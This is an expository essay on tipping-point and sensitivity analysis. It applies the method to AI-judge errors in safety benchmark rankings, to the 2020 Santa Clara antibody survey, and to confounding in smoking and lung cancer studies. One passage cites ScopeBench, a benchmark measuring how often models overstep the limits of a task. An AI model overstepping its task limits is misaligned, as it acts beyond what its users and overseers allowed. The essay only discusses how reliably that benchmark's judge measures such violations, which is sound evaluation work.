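A tipping-point report starts from a ranking and gives the error rates that would overturn it, whereas a rank set starts from a range of error rates and gives the ranks it permits. For these models, the report would show that A and B tie when the judge's sensitivity on A is two thirds of its sensitivity on B, and that B and C tie when its sensitivity on B is half its sensitivity on C. These ratios explain every change in the table, where A and B become interchangeable once the lowest allowed sensitivity falls to two thirds of the highest, and B and C once it falls to half.

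Rank sets suit a leaderboard, because ten models have 45 pairs and few readers want 45 tipping points. But someone has to choose the range for a rank set, and a reader who disagrees with it must redo the analysis, whereas a tipping point leaves that choice to the reader. Ameur and colleagues make a similar point about panels of judges, saying that the limit on how far the judges' errors depend on one another must come from outside evidence.

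Rank sets can be wide even when no AI judge is involved. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) computed rank intervals for SWE-bench Verified from sampling error alone, and the intervals for both leading systems ran from first to sixth place. A benchmark that uses an AI judge would also need an allowance for judge error.

Huang applies tipping-point analysis to the mix of tasks instead of the judge. The "sign-flip radius" is the smallest change in the weights on task types that would erase one agent's lead.

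### Why pooled validation cannot test a ranking

A developer who validates a judge usually mixes outputs from several models and reports one sensitivity and one specificity. Those may be the right figures for testing a conclusion that a harm rate is below a limit, if the mix resembles the outputs under evaluation. Testing a ranking of two models requires separate validation figures for each, because the tipping point is a difference or ratio between the judge's error rates on the two models.

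Averaging the Mistral judge's error rates for the two models in biology gives a sensitivity of 0.87 and a specificity of 0.37. These averages show that the judge is poor, but they show no bias towards Qwen. Correcting with these averages would put Qwen 53 points ahead.

*ScopeBench* compares how often eight models overstep the limits of a task, and it checks its judge more carefully than most studies do. In a blinded audit, the judge caught all 36 real violations, which supports a pooled sensitivity of at least 92% with 95% confidence. But the audit averaged only 4.5 violations per model. If a model contributed five and the judge caught them all, its sensitivity on that model could still be as low as 55%. This uncertainty is unlikely to change the order of the models with the lowest and highest estimated violation rates, 13% and 66%. Without false alarms, reversing them would require the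 judge's sensitivity to be about five times as high on the 66% model as on the 13% model. A much smaller difference in sensitivity could reverse the order of models whose rates are only a few points apart.

Testing the ranking of A and B would require labeled outputs from both models. The tipping ratio for sensitivity is 0.67, which a modest sample can exclude. If the judge catches 18 of 20 known harmful outputs from each model, the approximate 95% lower bound on the sensitivity ratio is 0.84. Ruling out a reversal from false positives takes far more labels, because a difference of about one percentage point in the false-positive rates is enough to erase the gap. If the judge wrongly flags six of 600 harmless outputs from each model, the upper bound on that difference is 0.95 points, just below the tipping point.

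## Benchmarks tested by flipping the judge's labels at random

The formulas so far work because a flag rate depends on the judge's errors in a simple way. For more complicated findings, such as the order of ten models or a correlation across 27 models, simulation is easier than algebra. The analyst flips each of the judge's labels with a small probability, say 5%, and recomputes the finding. The analyst repeats this several hundred times, records how often the finding holds, then raises the flip rate and starts again. The first rate at which the finding fails, if there is one, is its tipping point.

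### XL-SafetyBench

*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested language models with adversarial prompts written for ten countries, such as a request for help with a rental-deposit fraud specific to South Korea. The judge, GPT-5.2, agreed with human annotators on 82.9% of 700 responses.

To test whether the judge's errors mattered, they ran 1,000 simulations that flipped labels at random, based on the observed disagreement rates. They also tried higher rates, including double the assumed rates in the five countries outside their original validation set. The mean rank correlation with the original order, where 1 means no change, ranged from 0.933 to 0.975. In a list of ten models, swapping two neighbours lowers this correlation by 0.012, so 0.975 is equivalent to about two such swaps and 0.933 to five or six.

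Another finding was even more robust to the random flips. Among 27 models built for particular countries, those with low attack success rates often gave irrelevant or incoherent replies instead of refusing. The correlation between the attack success rate and the rate of such replies was −0.810 with the original labels and −0.806 on average after the flips.

The results held at every error rate simulated, so the simulations did not identify a tipping point. A mean correlation also doesn't show whether a particular claim held, such as which model was safest. Choi and colleagues caution that the simulations support robustness to random judge errors but do not rule out systematic bias.

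### Who shapes the goals in a collaboration

In *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026) used AI judges to label whether the user or the model had introduced each task requirement in 638 logged conversations. The labels don't concern harm, but the paper's findings depend on them in the same way that safety conclusions depend on a judge's labels. They corrupted the labels at rates up to 30%, ran 300 trials at each rate, and reported separately how often each finding still held.

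| Finding | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users do most of the goal-shaping, models most of the execution | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Models shape specific goals more than broad ones | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Models shape goals more in technical tasks | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Models' indirect influence on users' requirements grows during a conversation | 100% | 98% | 97% | 93% | 90% | 86% |

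Kim and colleagues describe all four findings as intact and point out that each held in at least 50% of trials. That standard is very lenient, because a comparison reduced to pure noise would still come out the original way about half the time. With a stricter standard of 95%, the fourth finding has a tipping point at a flip rate between 15% and 20%, and the other three have none in the range tested.

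One author checked samples of the judge's output by hand and found that 3.4% of the goals, 7.8% of the requirements and 4.9% of the influence labels were wrong. These error rates are well below 15%, but they cover only items the judge extracted, so they leave out any requirements it missed.

The 30% rate is also milder than it sounds, because each corrupted item received only one error drawn from seven types, such as a wrong speaker or a dropped requirement. Models originally accounted for 96% to 99% of the execution, and their share fell by 5 points at the 30% rate. It would have fallen by nearly 30 points if the simulation had credited 30% of that work to the wrong speaker.

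### Why equal random flipping rarely reverses a ranking

Flipping each label with probability e is equivalent to passing the labels through a second judge whose sensitivity and specificity are both 1 − e. That judge's J is 1 − 2e on every model, so the no-reversal result for equal errors applies. The expected gap between two models shrinks as e rises but keeps its sign until e reaches 50%. Below 50%, the order can reverse only by chance, depending on which labels get flipped.

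Take models A and B again, with 200 and 300 flags in 10,000 responses each. The last column uses a normal approximation.

| Flip rate | Expected flags, A | Expected flags, B | Gap | Trials in which the order reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 300 | 100 | none |
| 5% | 680 | 770 | 90 | 0.2% |
| 10% | 1,160 | 1,240 | 80 | 3% |
| 20% | 2,120 | 2,180 | 60 | 14% |
| 30% | 3,080 | 3,120 | 40 | 27% |
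| 50% | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 50% |

With ten times as many responses and the same flag rates, a 20% flip rate would reverse the order in fewer than one trial in 1,000. A large benchmark will therefore almost always pass this test, but its size does not correct for a judge that is more lenient towards one model.

The simulated judge is also unrealistic. Nearly all of A's responses are unflagged, so a 10% flip rate adds 980 flags and removes only 20. A real judge that wrongly flagged 10% of harmless responses could not have flagged only 2% of A's responses.

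The flips also add errors to labels that already contain some. If the judge is equally accurate on both models, its errors have already shrunk the gap between them, and the simulation shrinks it further when it should widen it. *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research*, a guide to validating diagnostic codes, describes a way to simulate the true values from the labels instead. The analyst uses a validation sample to estimate how likely a record is to be truly positive given its label, then repeatedly draws true values from those probabilities. For example, if 90% of flags are correct and 1% of unflagged responses are harmful, A has about 278 harmful responses and B about 367. To test a ranking this way, the analyst would have to estimate the probabilities for each model separately.

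Independent flips describe one real kind of error, a judge's inconsistency from one run to the next. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reran four judges on the same comparisons and found that some were inconsistent about 40 times as often as others. But judges also err in consistent directions. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), rewording the instructions to a single judge moved measured harmful rates by up to 24.2 percentage points. When Kim and colleagues replaced GPT-5.2 with a much smaller judge, Llama-3.1-8B, the share of requirements traced to the model's messages rose from 37% to 77%.

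### Errors concentrated in one group

*Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) uses a simulation to show how much the direction of the errors matters. Half of the 10,000 imaginary patients took a new antibiotic and half took a standard one. A positive is an adverse event, such as a rash. The new drug raised the log-odds of an event by 1.0, and three simulated AI annotators read the patients' notes. The event rates below are approximations derived from the simulation's design.

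| Annotator's errors | Accuracy | Event rate, standard drug | Event rate, new drug | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the true labels) | 100% | 30% | 50% | 1.00 |
| Flips 15% of all labels at random | 85.0% | 36% | 50% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of events on the new drug, 1% on the standard one | 93.6% | 30% | 38% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of events on the new drug, 30% on the standard one | 93.8% | 21% | 49% | 1.43 |

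The least accurate annotator produces the smallest bias. The second annotator in the table makes fewer than half as many mistakes, but nearly all of them hide harm caused by the new drug, so the drug looks much safer than it is.

None of the three reversed the result. But if the second annotator missed 40% of events on the new drug instead of 25%, the measured difference between the drugs would disappear, even though the annotator would still be about 90% accurate. Random flips could not erase the difference at any rate below 50%.

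Yang and Wang also found a reversal in real data. They reanalysed a study of how Russian state television assigns credit and blame for economic news, replacing the human coders with various language models. Labels from some models reproduced the original finding that officials were more likely to get credit for good news, while labels from others implied that officials were more likely to get blame for bad news.

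*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) found tipping points for image classifiers by increasing the share of real errors. Northcutt and colleagues identified wrong labels in the answer keys of ten datasets and had people check them. Larger models tended to reproduce these wrong labels, which earned them undeserved credit. On ImageNet, a standard image dataset, a small model would truly outperform a larger one if the prevalence of mislabelled images rose by 6%. Such a small increase could reverse the order because the errors favoured the larger model.

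### Flipping labels in the direction that hurts

A better simulation looks for the errors that would do the most damage to the conclusion:

1. Pick one model and one kind of error. If the conclusion is that A is safer than B, the harmful errors are missed harms on A and false alarms on B.
2. Flip only those labels, and leave the rest alone, until the conclusion reverses.
3. Report the smallest number of flips that reverses it, both as a share of the labels that could be wrong in that way and as a judge error rate.

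For a simple count, no simulation is necessary. A has 200 flags and B has 300, so 101 flips are enough.

| Labels flipped | Flips needed | Share of those labels | What it implies about the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's unflagged responses | 101 | 1.03% of 9,800 | It caught 200 of A's 301 harms, a sensitivity of 66% |
| B's flagged responses | 101 | 34% of 300 | It wrongly flagged 101 of B's 9,801 harmless responses, or 1.03% |

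Flipping 5% of labels at random changes about 1,000 labels across the two models and almost never reverses their order. About a tenth as many errors are enough to reverse it if they are all harmful responses from A that the judge missed. These errors make up only 1% of A's unflagged responses but a third of A's harmful ones, and a reader may have good reason to think the judge is better than that.

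The result also shows which labels to check. People could read all 300 of B's flagged responses and a random 300 of A's unflagged ones. If they found no harm in A's sample, the rule of three would put the share of A's unflagged responses that are harmful below about 1%, just low enough to exclude the tipping point.

To allow for sampling error, the analyst can stop flipping when the difference between the models is no longer statistically significant. For A and B, that takes about 55 flips on A instead of 101. Medical researchers call this count the fragility index. *Fragility measures for typical cases* describes the usual procedure, which adds events to the trial group with fewer until the result is no longer significant.

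When a finding is not a simple count, some labels affect it more than others, and the analyst has to search for the most influential ones. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, which studied leaderboards that rank models by votes between pairs of answers. They estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models, deleted the most influential votes and recalculated the ranking. Deleting two of 57,477 human votes changed the top model on Chatbot Arena. In a version with an AI judge's votes, changing the top model required deleting nine of 49,938. Both of the deleted human votes were losses by the second-placed model to models ranked below 40th, and a strong AI judge rated them atypical. Huang and colleagues deleted votes rather than flipping them, but they were also looking for the smallest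 change that overturns a result.

Some findings would be overturned only if the judge made many errors in the same direction. In the collaboration study, users accounted for at least 75% of the goal-shaping in every type of task. Even in the closest case, a third of the users' credit would have to belong to the models for the two to be equal. The judge did sometimes make errors in this direction, crediting users with requirements that a model had worked out from a broad goal. But only nine of the 184 influence labels checked manually were wrong for any reason.

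The order of the two safest models in XL-SafetyBench is less secure. Attacks succeeded on 2.8% of 4,500 prompts against Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 5.9% of 4,500 against Claude 4.6 Opus. If an analyst flipped both models' labels at random at the overall disagreement rate of 17.1%, the order would reverse in only about one trial in 200. But the two models would tie if the judge had missed about 140 harmful responses from Sonnet alone, or 3.1% of its responses. The judge would then have caught only 47% of Sonnet's harmful responses and all of Opus's. XL-SafetyBench reports the judge's agreement with humans only for all models pooled, so its validation figures cannot rule out a difference that large.

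## The 2020 Santa Clara antibody survey and the specificity of its test

On 3 and 4 April 2020, a team based at Stanford University tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies to the coronavirus, a sign of past infection. Fifty of them, or 1.5%, tested positive. The county had about 1.9 million residents and 956 confirmed cases. In a preprint posted on 11 April, the team concluded that between 48,000 and 81,000 residents had caught the virus, or 50 to 85 times the number of confirmed cases.

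If that was right, the virus was much less deadly than it seemed. The team's figures implied that it killed 0.12% to 0.2% of the people it infected, while estimates from places with outbreaks ran from 0.5% to 1%. Critics replied that most or all of the 50 positives might be false. (An AI judge with a low flag rate poses the same arithmetic.)

### From 1.5% to between 2.5% and 4.2%

The team first weighted the participants to match the county by sex, ethnicity and zip code, which raised the positive share from 1.5% to 2.81%. It then corrected for the test's errors, using two sets of validation data. In the manufacturer's data, the test was right on 369 of 371 samples known to be negative and 78 of 85 known to be positive. In the team's own laboratory, it was right on 30 of 30 negatives and 25 of 37 positives.

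The Rogan-Gladen formula reproduces both ends of the published range. The manufacturer's data give (0.0281 − 0.0054) / (0.918 + 0.995 − 1), or 2.49%. The team's own data give 0.0281 / 0.676, or 4.16%. The higher figure assumes, based on 30 samples, that the test never produces a false positive.

### The tipping specificity

If none of the participants had caught the virus, all 50 positives would be false. That would require a false positive rate of 50/3,330, or 1.5%, which corresponds to a specificity of 98.5%. Sensitivity wouldn't matter in this case, because there would be no infections to miss.

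The team claimed much more than that someone in the county had caught the virus, and stronger claims need a more specific test to support them. The table uses the raw positive share and a sensitivity of 80%. Each conclusion fails if specificity is at or below the value in the last column.

| Conclusion | Share infected at the tipping point | False positives among the 50 | Tipping specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
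| Some participants had caught the virus | 0 | 50 | 98.50% |
| Infections outnumbered confirmed cases | 0.05% | 49 | 98.54% |
| Infections were over 10 times confirmed cases | 0.50% | 37 | 98.89% |
| Infections were over 25 times confirmed cases | 1.24% | 17 | 99.48% |
| Infections were over 50 times confirmed cases | 2.48% | none possible | none is high enough |

The dispute is therefore over about one percentage point of specificity. At 99.5% the survey implies roughly 25 infections for every confirmed case, and at 98.5% it implies none. Reaching the claimed ratio of 50 or more also requires the weighting, because at this sensitivity the raw data give a lower ratio even if the test never gives a false positive.

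The Stanford Daily's *Stanford study finds COVID-19 cases were undercounted 50- to 85-fold* (2020) reports that the preprint gave a more lenient threshold, with the lower end of the estimate reaching zero only if specificity fell below 97.9%. The team probably based this on the weighted share of 2.81%. But if nobody had caught the virus and the test erred equally often on everyone, the raw and weighted shares would differ only by chance, and the raw share would be the better estimate of the false positive rate. Even with the weighted share, allowing for sampling error gives nearly the same threshold as the raw share. The lower end of its 95% interval was 1.45%, which corresponds to a specificity of 98.55%.

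### Two false positives in 401 samples

The test correctly classified 399 of the 401 known negatives in the combined first validation data, a specificity of 99.5%. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (Toulis, 2020) gives an exact 95% interval for the false positive rate of 0.06% to 1.79%, which includes the tipping point of 1.5%. At that rate, 401 negatives would produce six false positives on average, but two or fewer about 6% of the time.

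Chance also affects the survey count. If no participant had caught the virus, none of the 3,731 survey and validation samples would contain antibodies to it, and all 52 positive results would be false. A split at least as lopsided as 50 in the survey and two in the validation samples would then happen about 7% of the time. The first data therefore favoured some real infections, but not strongly enough to meet the usual 5% standard.

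The survey's result is so close to the tipping point that the choice of statistical method can change the verdict. *Confidence Intervals for Seroprevalence* (DiCiccio, Romano and colleagues, 2021) applied a standard formula to the first data and got an interval of 0.3% to 2.2%, which excludes zero. In simulations based on the survey, however, the formula's intervals contained the true value only about 90% of the time instead of the intended 95%. Toulis tested every combination of prevalence, sensitivity and false positive rate against the data and could not exclude any prevalence from 0 to 2%. If the false positive rate was 0.5%, his range narrowed to 0.7% to 1.5%.

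The preprint's intervals were too narrow. Two researchers told The Stanford Daily that the team seemed to have divided by the sample size one time too many when calculating the standard error. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, said the team owed an apology for avoidable errors like these. He also said that the data were consistent with a prevalence of zero, though the true prevalence was obviously higher.

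People later confused these two points. Jay Bhattacharya, a co-author of the survey, wrote in 2023 that Gelman had wrongly thought the team ignored false positives and had later recanted. Gelman (2024), in *Stanford medical school professor misrepresents what I wrote*, replied that he had neither thought this nor recanted. He had criticized the team for not properly allowing for uncertainty in the false positive rate, and had never called the team's estimate false.

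John Ioannidis and Eran Bendavid, who both worked on the survey, came close to conceding the statistical point in a later paper, *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (Cai, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2020). The paper reanalysed the survey using only the manufacturer's 371 negatives. All but one of its intervals included zero, and it could draw no strong conclusion about the lower bound. By then, though, the team had much more validation data.

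### Thirteen validation studies

The team's revised preprint of 27 April used 13 sets of known negatives, in which the test was right on 3,308 of 3,324 samples. The estimated specificity was still 99.5%, but its 95% interval narrowed to 99.2% to 99.7%, well above the tipping point. If the test had the same specificity everywhere and nobody surveyed had caught the virus, a split as uneven as 50 false positives in the survey and 16 in the validation data would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times. The revised interval for prevalence, before weighting, was 0.7% to 1.8%.

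The assumption that specificity was the same everywhere is hard to defend, because the false positives are very unevenly spread across the separate counts Gelman listed in *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study* (2020).

| Validation studies | Known negatives | False positives | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven studies with no false positives | 2,412 | 0 | 0 |
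| The manufacturer's study, with a revised count | 371 | 3 | 0.8% |
| One study of 200 samples | 200 | 2 | 1.0% |
| Four studies of 31 to 150 samples | 341 | 11 | 3.2% |
| All 13 | 3,324 | 16 | 0.5% |

In each of the last four studies, the false positive rate was above the tipping point of 1.5%. At the pooled rate, those four would have had between one and two false positives in total, but they had 11. Picking out the worst four exaggerates the contrast, but Gelman and Carpenter cite an analysis of the full data by the Berkeley statistician Will Fithian, who also found that the studies were incompatible with a constant specificity. He found that once specificity could vary, the survey no longer ruled out a prevalence of zero.

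The survey's result depends on the test's specificity on the two days it was conducted. If specificity varies between occasions, the 3,324 samples are much less informative than their number suggests, because they come from only 13 occasions. The survey itself rules out a false positive rate as high as 3.2%, which would have produced about 107 positives rather than the 50 observed. But it can't rule out a rate of 1.5%, or one slightly lower.

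### What the Bayesian results owed to the prior

Gelman and Carpenter modelled this variation by treating each study's specificity, including the survey's own, as a draw from a common distribution. The distribution is normal on the log-odds scale, ln[Sp/(1 − Sp)], and its standard deviation, σ, measures how much specificity varies between studies. Setting σ to zero is equivalent to pooling all the samples, as the survey team did. Gelman and Carpenter modelled sensitivity in the same way, with its own σ, but had only three studies, in which the test caught 78 of 85, 27 of 37 and 25 of 35 known positives.

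Three studies provide little information about how much sensitivity varies, so the estimate of σ depends heavily on its prior. Under the weak prior, σ could easily be as large as 1, enough to move a typical sensitivity of 80% down to 60% or up to 92%. Under the stronger prior, σ is more likely to be around 0.3 or less. At 0.3, a new study's sensitivity has about a two-thirds chance of falling between 78% and 87%.

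| Validation data | Accuracy between studies | 95% interval for prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| First preprint, 401 negatives | Constant | 0 to 1.8% |
| Revised preprint, 13 studies | Constant | 0.7% to 1.9% |
| Revised preprint, 13 studies | Varies, weak prior | 0 to 16% |
| Revised preprint, 13 studies | Varies, stronger prior | 0.1% to 2.1% |

All four intervals ignore the demographic weighting. The second comes from Gelman's blog post and the others from the paper with Carpenter.

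The extra validation data raised the lower end of the range from 0 to 0.7%, but allowing accuracy to vary moved it most of the way back to 0. The lower end depends mainly on specificity, and the upper end on sensitivity. For 16% of people to have had the virus when only 1.5% tested positive, the test would have to detect only about 9% of infections, whereas the lowest sensitivity found in the three studies was 71%. Gelman and Carpenter thought such values unrealistic, so they tightened the prior.

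Gelman and Vehtari (2022), in *Sensitivity and specificity in coronavirus testing*, measured this dependence by taking the model with the weak prior on σ and slightly strengthening and weakening each part of it. Changing the priors on the test's average accuracy moved the prevalence estimate about eight times as much as changing the weight given to the survey's 50 positives.

With the stronger prior, the interval corresponds to between about 2,000 and 40,000 infections, or roughly 2 to 42 times the confirmed cases. The lower figure is sensitive to the choice of priors and interval. In a blog post, Gelman used slightly different priors and a different type of interval, and preferred a range of 0.3% to 2.4%, which puts the minimum at about six times the confirmed cases. Gelman and Carpenter concluded that the data were compatible with both the team's claim of 50 to 85 times and an infection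 rate near zero.

A reader who had just the tipping point would only have needed to judge whether the false positive rate on those two days in April could have been 1.5%. Some readers will think this unlikely because nine of the 13 studies, with 90% of the samples, had lower rates. Others will think it plausible because the other four had rates at least that high. The tipping point can't settle that disagreement, because the answer depends on which of the 13 studies most resembled the survey.

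### Stored blood and drive-through volunteers

The validation negatives included blood taken before the pandemic, which can reliably be treated as negative. But the test may not perform equally well on people at a drive-through site. Gelman and Carpenter list the relevance of the earlier accuracy data as one of the two biggest assumptions in their analysis. Their model allows the survey to differ from the validation studies only about as much as those studies differ from one another.

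Evidence from other products doesn't help much. Toulis looked at 12 other antibody tests that US regulators had authorised. Their estimated false positive rates ranged from 0 to 5.6%, with a median of 0.35%, so a rate of 1.5% would have been high but not extraordinary. It would have been more direct to retest the 50 positives with a different test, as Gelman and Carpenter suggest for such surveys. *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* found that the chance that a positive participant really had antibodies could be almost anything from 0 to 100%.

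The other big assumption was that the participants were typical of the county. They had volunteered through Facebook advertisements, and Johns Hopkins' *COVID-19 Antibody Seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* points out that people who had been ill may have been keener to sign up. Bhattacharya's wife had also emailed parents at a local high school to advertise the study. He said that the team had not authorised the email, that it attracted many people from wealthier and healthier areas, and that they took steps to correct for this.

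Knowing the test's specificity would not show whether infected people were more likely to volunteer, but that bias has its own tipping point. If the specificity was 99.5% and the sensitivity 80%, about 1.3% of the participants had caught the virus. Infected people would then have to be about 25 times as likely as others to take part for infections in the county to merely equal confirmed cases, and about 2.5 times as likely for infections to be only ten times confirmed cases. A factor of 25 is hard to believe, but 2.5 is plausible, because tests were scarce and anyone with a recent cough might have wanted one.

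Weighting could not remove this bias, because it adjusts only for the traits it includes. Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Using Bayesian analysis to account for uncertainty and adjust for bias*, also objected that the team had not adjusted for age, and that spreading 50 positives over 58 zip codes made the weights very noisy. In the published article, *COVID-19 antibody seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* (2021), weighting raised the estimated prevalence from 1.2% to 2.8%. The article's main estimate was 53,000 infections, compared with about 1,200 confirmed cases.

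Other samples from the San Francisco Bay Area in early April 2020 point to a lower rate. *SARS-CoV-2 seroprevalence and neutralizing activity in donor and patient blood* reports antibodies in one of 387 patients admitted to hospital for non-respiratory conditions (0.26%) and one of 1,000 blood donors (0.1%). At a prevalence of 1.3%, a test that caught 80% of infections would have found about ten among the donors. But donors and hospital patients aren't typical residents either, and the virus may have spread unevenly across the region. If the Santa Clara figure was too high, we can't tell from these samples whether the cause was false positives or the way volunteers selected themselves.

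## Smoking and lung cancer: sensitivity parameters in causal inference

The Santa Clara volunteers may have differed from their neighbours in ways that nobody recorded. Researchers who compare smokers with nonsmokers have the same problem. They can't assign people to smoke, so a difference in disease may come from something else that is more common among smokers. A trait that influences both who is exposed and who falls ill is called a confounder. If researchers have recorded it, as they usually have with age, they can compare people who share it. If they haven't, the bias it causes remains however large the study is.

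Zhang and Small (2026), in *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies*, describe a typical case. Women who consumed 150 to 300 mg of caffeine a day during pregnancy were 2.3 times as likely to have a baby of low birth weight, with a 95% interval from 1.1 to 5.2. The original study adjusted for smoking, alcohol and marijuana, but not for cocaine. Unrecorded habits that raised the risk by 10% would have been enough to lower the bottom of the interval to 1, meaning no effect. A later trial switched some pregnant coffee drinkers to decaffeinated coffee and found no effect on low birth weight.

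The association between smoking and lung cancer was much larger. By the late 1950s, studies had found that smokers were about nine times as likely as nonsmokers to get the disease. The statistician R. A. Fisher objected that a gene might make people more likely to smoke and, separately, more likely to develop lung cancer. Nobody at the time could test for such a gene.

### Nine times as common among smokers

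Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues (1959), in *Smoking and lung cancer*, allowed that a hidden factor might exist and worked out how common it would have to be. Suppose that smoking is harmless, that a share a of smokers and a share b of nonsmokers carry the factor, and that carriers are γ times as likely as other people to get lung cancer. The ratio of smokers' risk to nonsmokers' risk is then

RR = [1 + (γ − 1)a] / [1 + (γ − 1)b]

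As γ grows, this ratio approaches a/b but never exceeds it. To explain a ninefold risk, a factor must therefore be at least nine times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers. If 5% of nonsmokers carried it, at least 45% of smokers would have to. If more than about 11% of nonsmokers carried it, it could not explain the full ninefold risk.

Those figures assume a factor so powerful that practically nobody gets lung cancer without it. A weaker factor that multiplied the risk by 20 would have to be at least 15.5 times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers. Cornfield and colleagues reached a single threshold for how much more common the factor must be by giving its effect on risk the value most damaging to their conclusion. The tipping sensitivity p/τ is derived the same way, with perfect specificity as the most damaging value.

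Settling the argument took more than the algebra. Zwahlen (2009), in *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality*, calls the hidden factor the hardest challenge that Cornfield and colleagues faced. They replied that nobody had suggested a plausible candidate, and that heavy smokers had about 60 times the risk of nonsmokers, so a factor that explained the difference would have to be at least about 60 times as common among heavy smokers. They also had other kinds of evidence. The critic Joseph Berkson had suggested that the studies enrolled unusually healthy nonsmokers. If so, the gap between the groups should have narrowed as the studies went on, but it widened.

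Geneticists eventually found variants on chromosome 15 that affect both smoking and lung cancer, as Fisher had suggested. Zhang and Small report that, at a given level of smoking, people with two copies had 1.7 times the odds of lung cancer. That effect is far too small to explain a ninefold risk. The ratio in the formula also can't exceed γ, which is 1.7 here, so even if every smoker and no nonsmoker had two copies, adjusting for the gene would reduce the ninefold risk only to about 5.3-fold.

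### The E-value

A hidden factor can meet Cornfield's condition and still be too weak to explain the association. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, derived a stricter condition that uses two numbers. One, RR_EU, is how many times as common the factor is among exposed people. The other, RR_UD, is the most by which the factor multiplies the risk of disease. Together they can inflate an observed risk ratio by at most

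B = (RR_EU × RR_UD) / (RR_EU + RR_UD − 1)

The formula also covers factors with more than two levels and several factors acting together, where the two numbers describe the whole combination. B must be at least 9 to explain away a ninefold risk. If both numbers are 9, B is only 81/17, or about 4.8, and smoking would still nearly double the risk.

| Factor multiplies lung cancer risk by | It must be this many times as common among smokers |
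|---|---|
| 9 | none is high enough |
| 10 | 81 |
| 12 | 33 |
| 17.5 | 17.5 |
| 33 | 12 |
| no upper limit | 9 |

These pairs form a curve, much as the tipping points for a judge form a line. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, proposed reporting the point at which the two numbers are equal, which they called the E-value. Setting both to x gives x²/(2x − 1) = RR, and the solution is

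E-value = RR + √(RR(RR − 1))

For a risk ratio of 9, the E-value is 9 + √72, or about 17.5. VanderWeele and Ding recommend also calculating an E-value for the end of the confidence interval nearest to no effect. A later study by Hammond matched 36,975 heavy smokers to similar men who had never smoked regularly. The ratio of lung cancer deaths was 9.17, with a confidence interval starting at 5.04. The E-value for 5.04 is about 9.6.

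An E-value of 17.5 means that a weaker factor could not explain the association, but a factor of that strength would not necessarily explain it either, because its effect also depends on how common it is. If all smokers and 5.7% of nonsmokers carried such a factor, it would produce the whole ninefold risk. If 10% of smokers and 0.57% of nonsmokers carried it, it would still be 17.5 times as common among smokers and just as dangerous to its carriers, but it would produce a risk ratio of only 2.4.

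### Comparing hidden variables with recorded ones

Another sensitivity parameter, Paul Rosenbaum's Γ (gamma), is for studies that match exposed people to similar unexposed people. Two men who look alike in the data may still differ in their odds of being the smoker, and Γ is the largest ratio of those odds that the analyst allows. At Γ = 1, both men are equally likely to be the smoker. The analyst raises Γ until the result is no longer statistically significant in the worst case. If smoking is harmless, then among pairs in which only one man died of lung cancer, the odds that it was the smoker cannot exceed Γ. The tipping point in Hammond's pairs is therefore about 5, the lower end of the interval for the ratio of deaths.

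For linear regression, Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making Sense of Sensitivity*, proposed the robustness value. It is the share of the remaining variation in both the exposure and the outcome that a confounder would have to explain to reduce the estimated effect to zero. "Remaining" means after adjustment for the recorded variables. The robustness value is

RV = ½[√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²]

where f is the estimate's t-statistic divided by the square root of the degrees of freedom. In their example, refugees from Darfur who had been injured in attacks were more supportive of peace. With a t-statistic of 4.18 and 783 degrees of freedom, f is 0.149 and the robustness value is 13.9%.

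Few readers know whether 13.9% is a lot, so Cinelli and Hazlett draw a contour plot. The horizontal axis is the share of the exposure's variation that a confounder explains, the vertical axis is the share of the outcome's variation that it explains, and each contour joins points with the same corrected estimate. They mark where a confounder as strong as a recorded variable would fall. In the Darfur study they used gender, which explained about 12% of the remaining variation in attitudes but less than 1% of the variation in who was injured. Even a confounder three times as strong as gender would leave the estimate above zero. A validation estimate marked on a judge's contour plot gives readers the same kind of reference point.

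Zhang and Small suggest a simpler comparison that needs only a published regression table. In one study, sisters who had lost a sibling completed 0.52 fewer years of education. The researchers had not recorded whether the sibling who died had been disabled, which could affect both the death and the sister's schooling. In the same regression, having a mother who gave birth as a teenager was associated with 0.23 fewer years. A reader who thinks a sibling's disability matters no more than having a teenage mother can conclude that the loss itself had some effect. That conclusion no longer follows if the reader allows for sampling error, because the teenage-mother effect could be as large as 0.38 years and the effect of the loss as small as 0.34.

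These comparisons help only if the study recorded the variables that matter. In the 1970s, Cameron and Pauling compared 100 terminal cancer patients who took vitamin C with 1,000 who did not, matched on age, sex and type of tumour. The vitamin C patients lived about 160 days longer, with an interval from 100 to 220 days. The researchers had not adjusted for the stage of the disease, so a hidden difference that accounted for 100 days of survival was more plausible than it may sound. A cancer specialist later found evidence that doctors had declared the vitamin C patients terminally ill much earlier in their illness, and randomized trials found no benefit from the vitamin.

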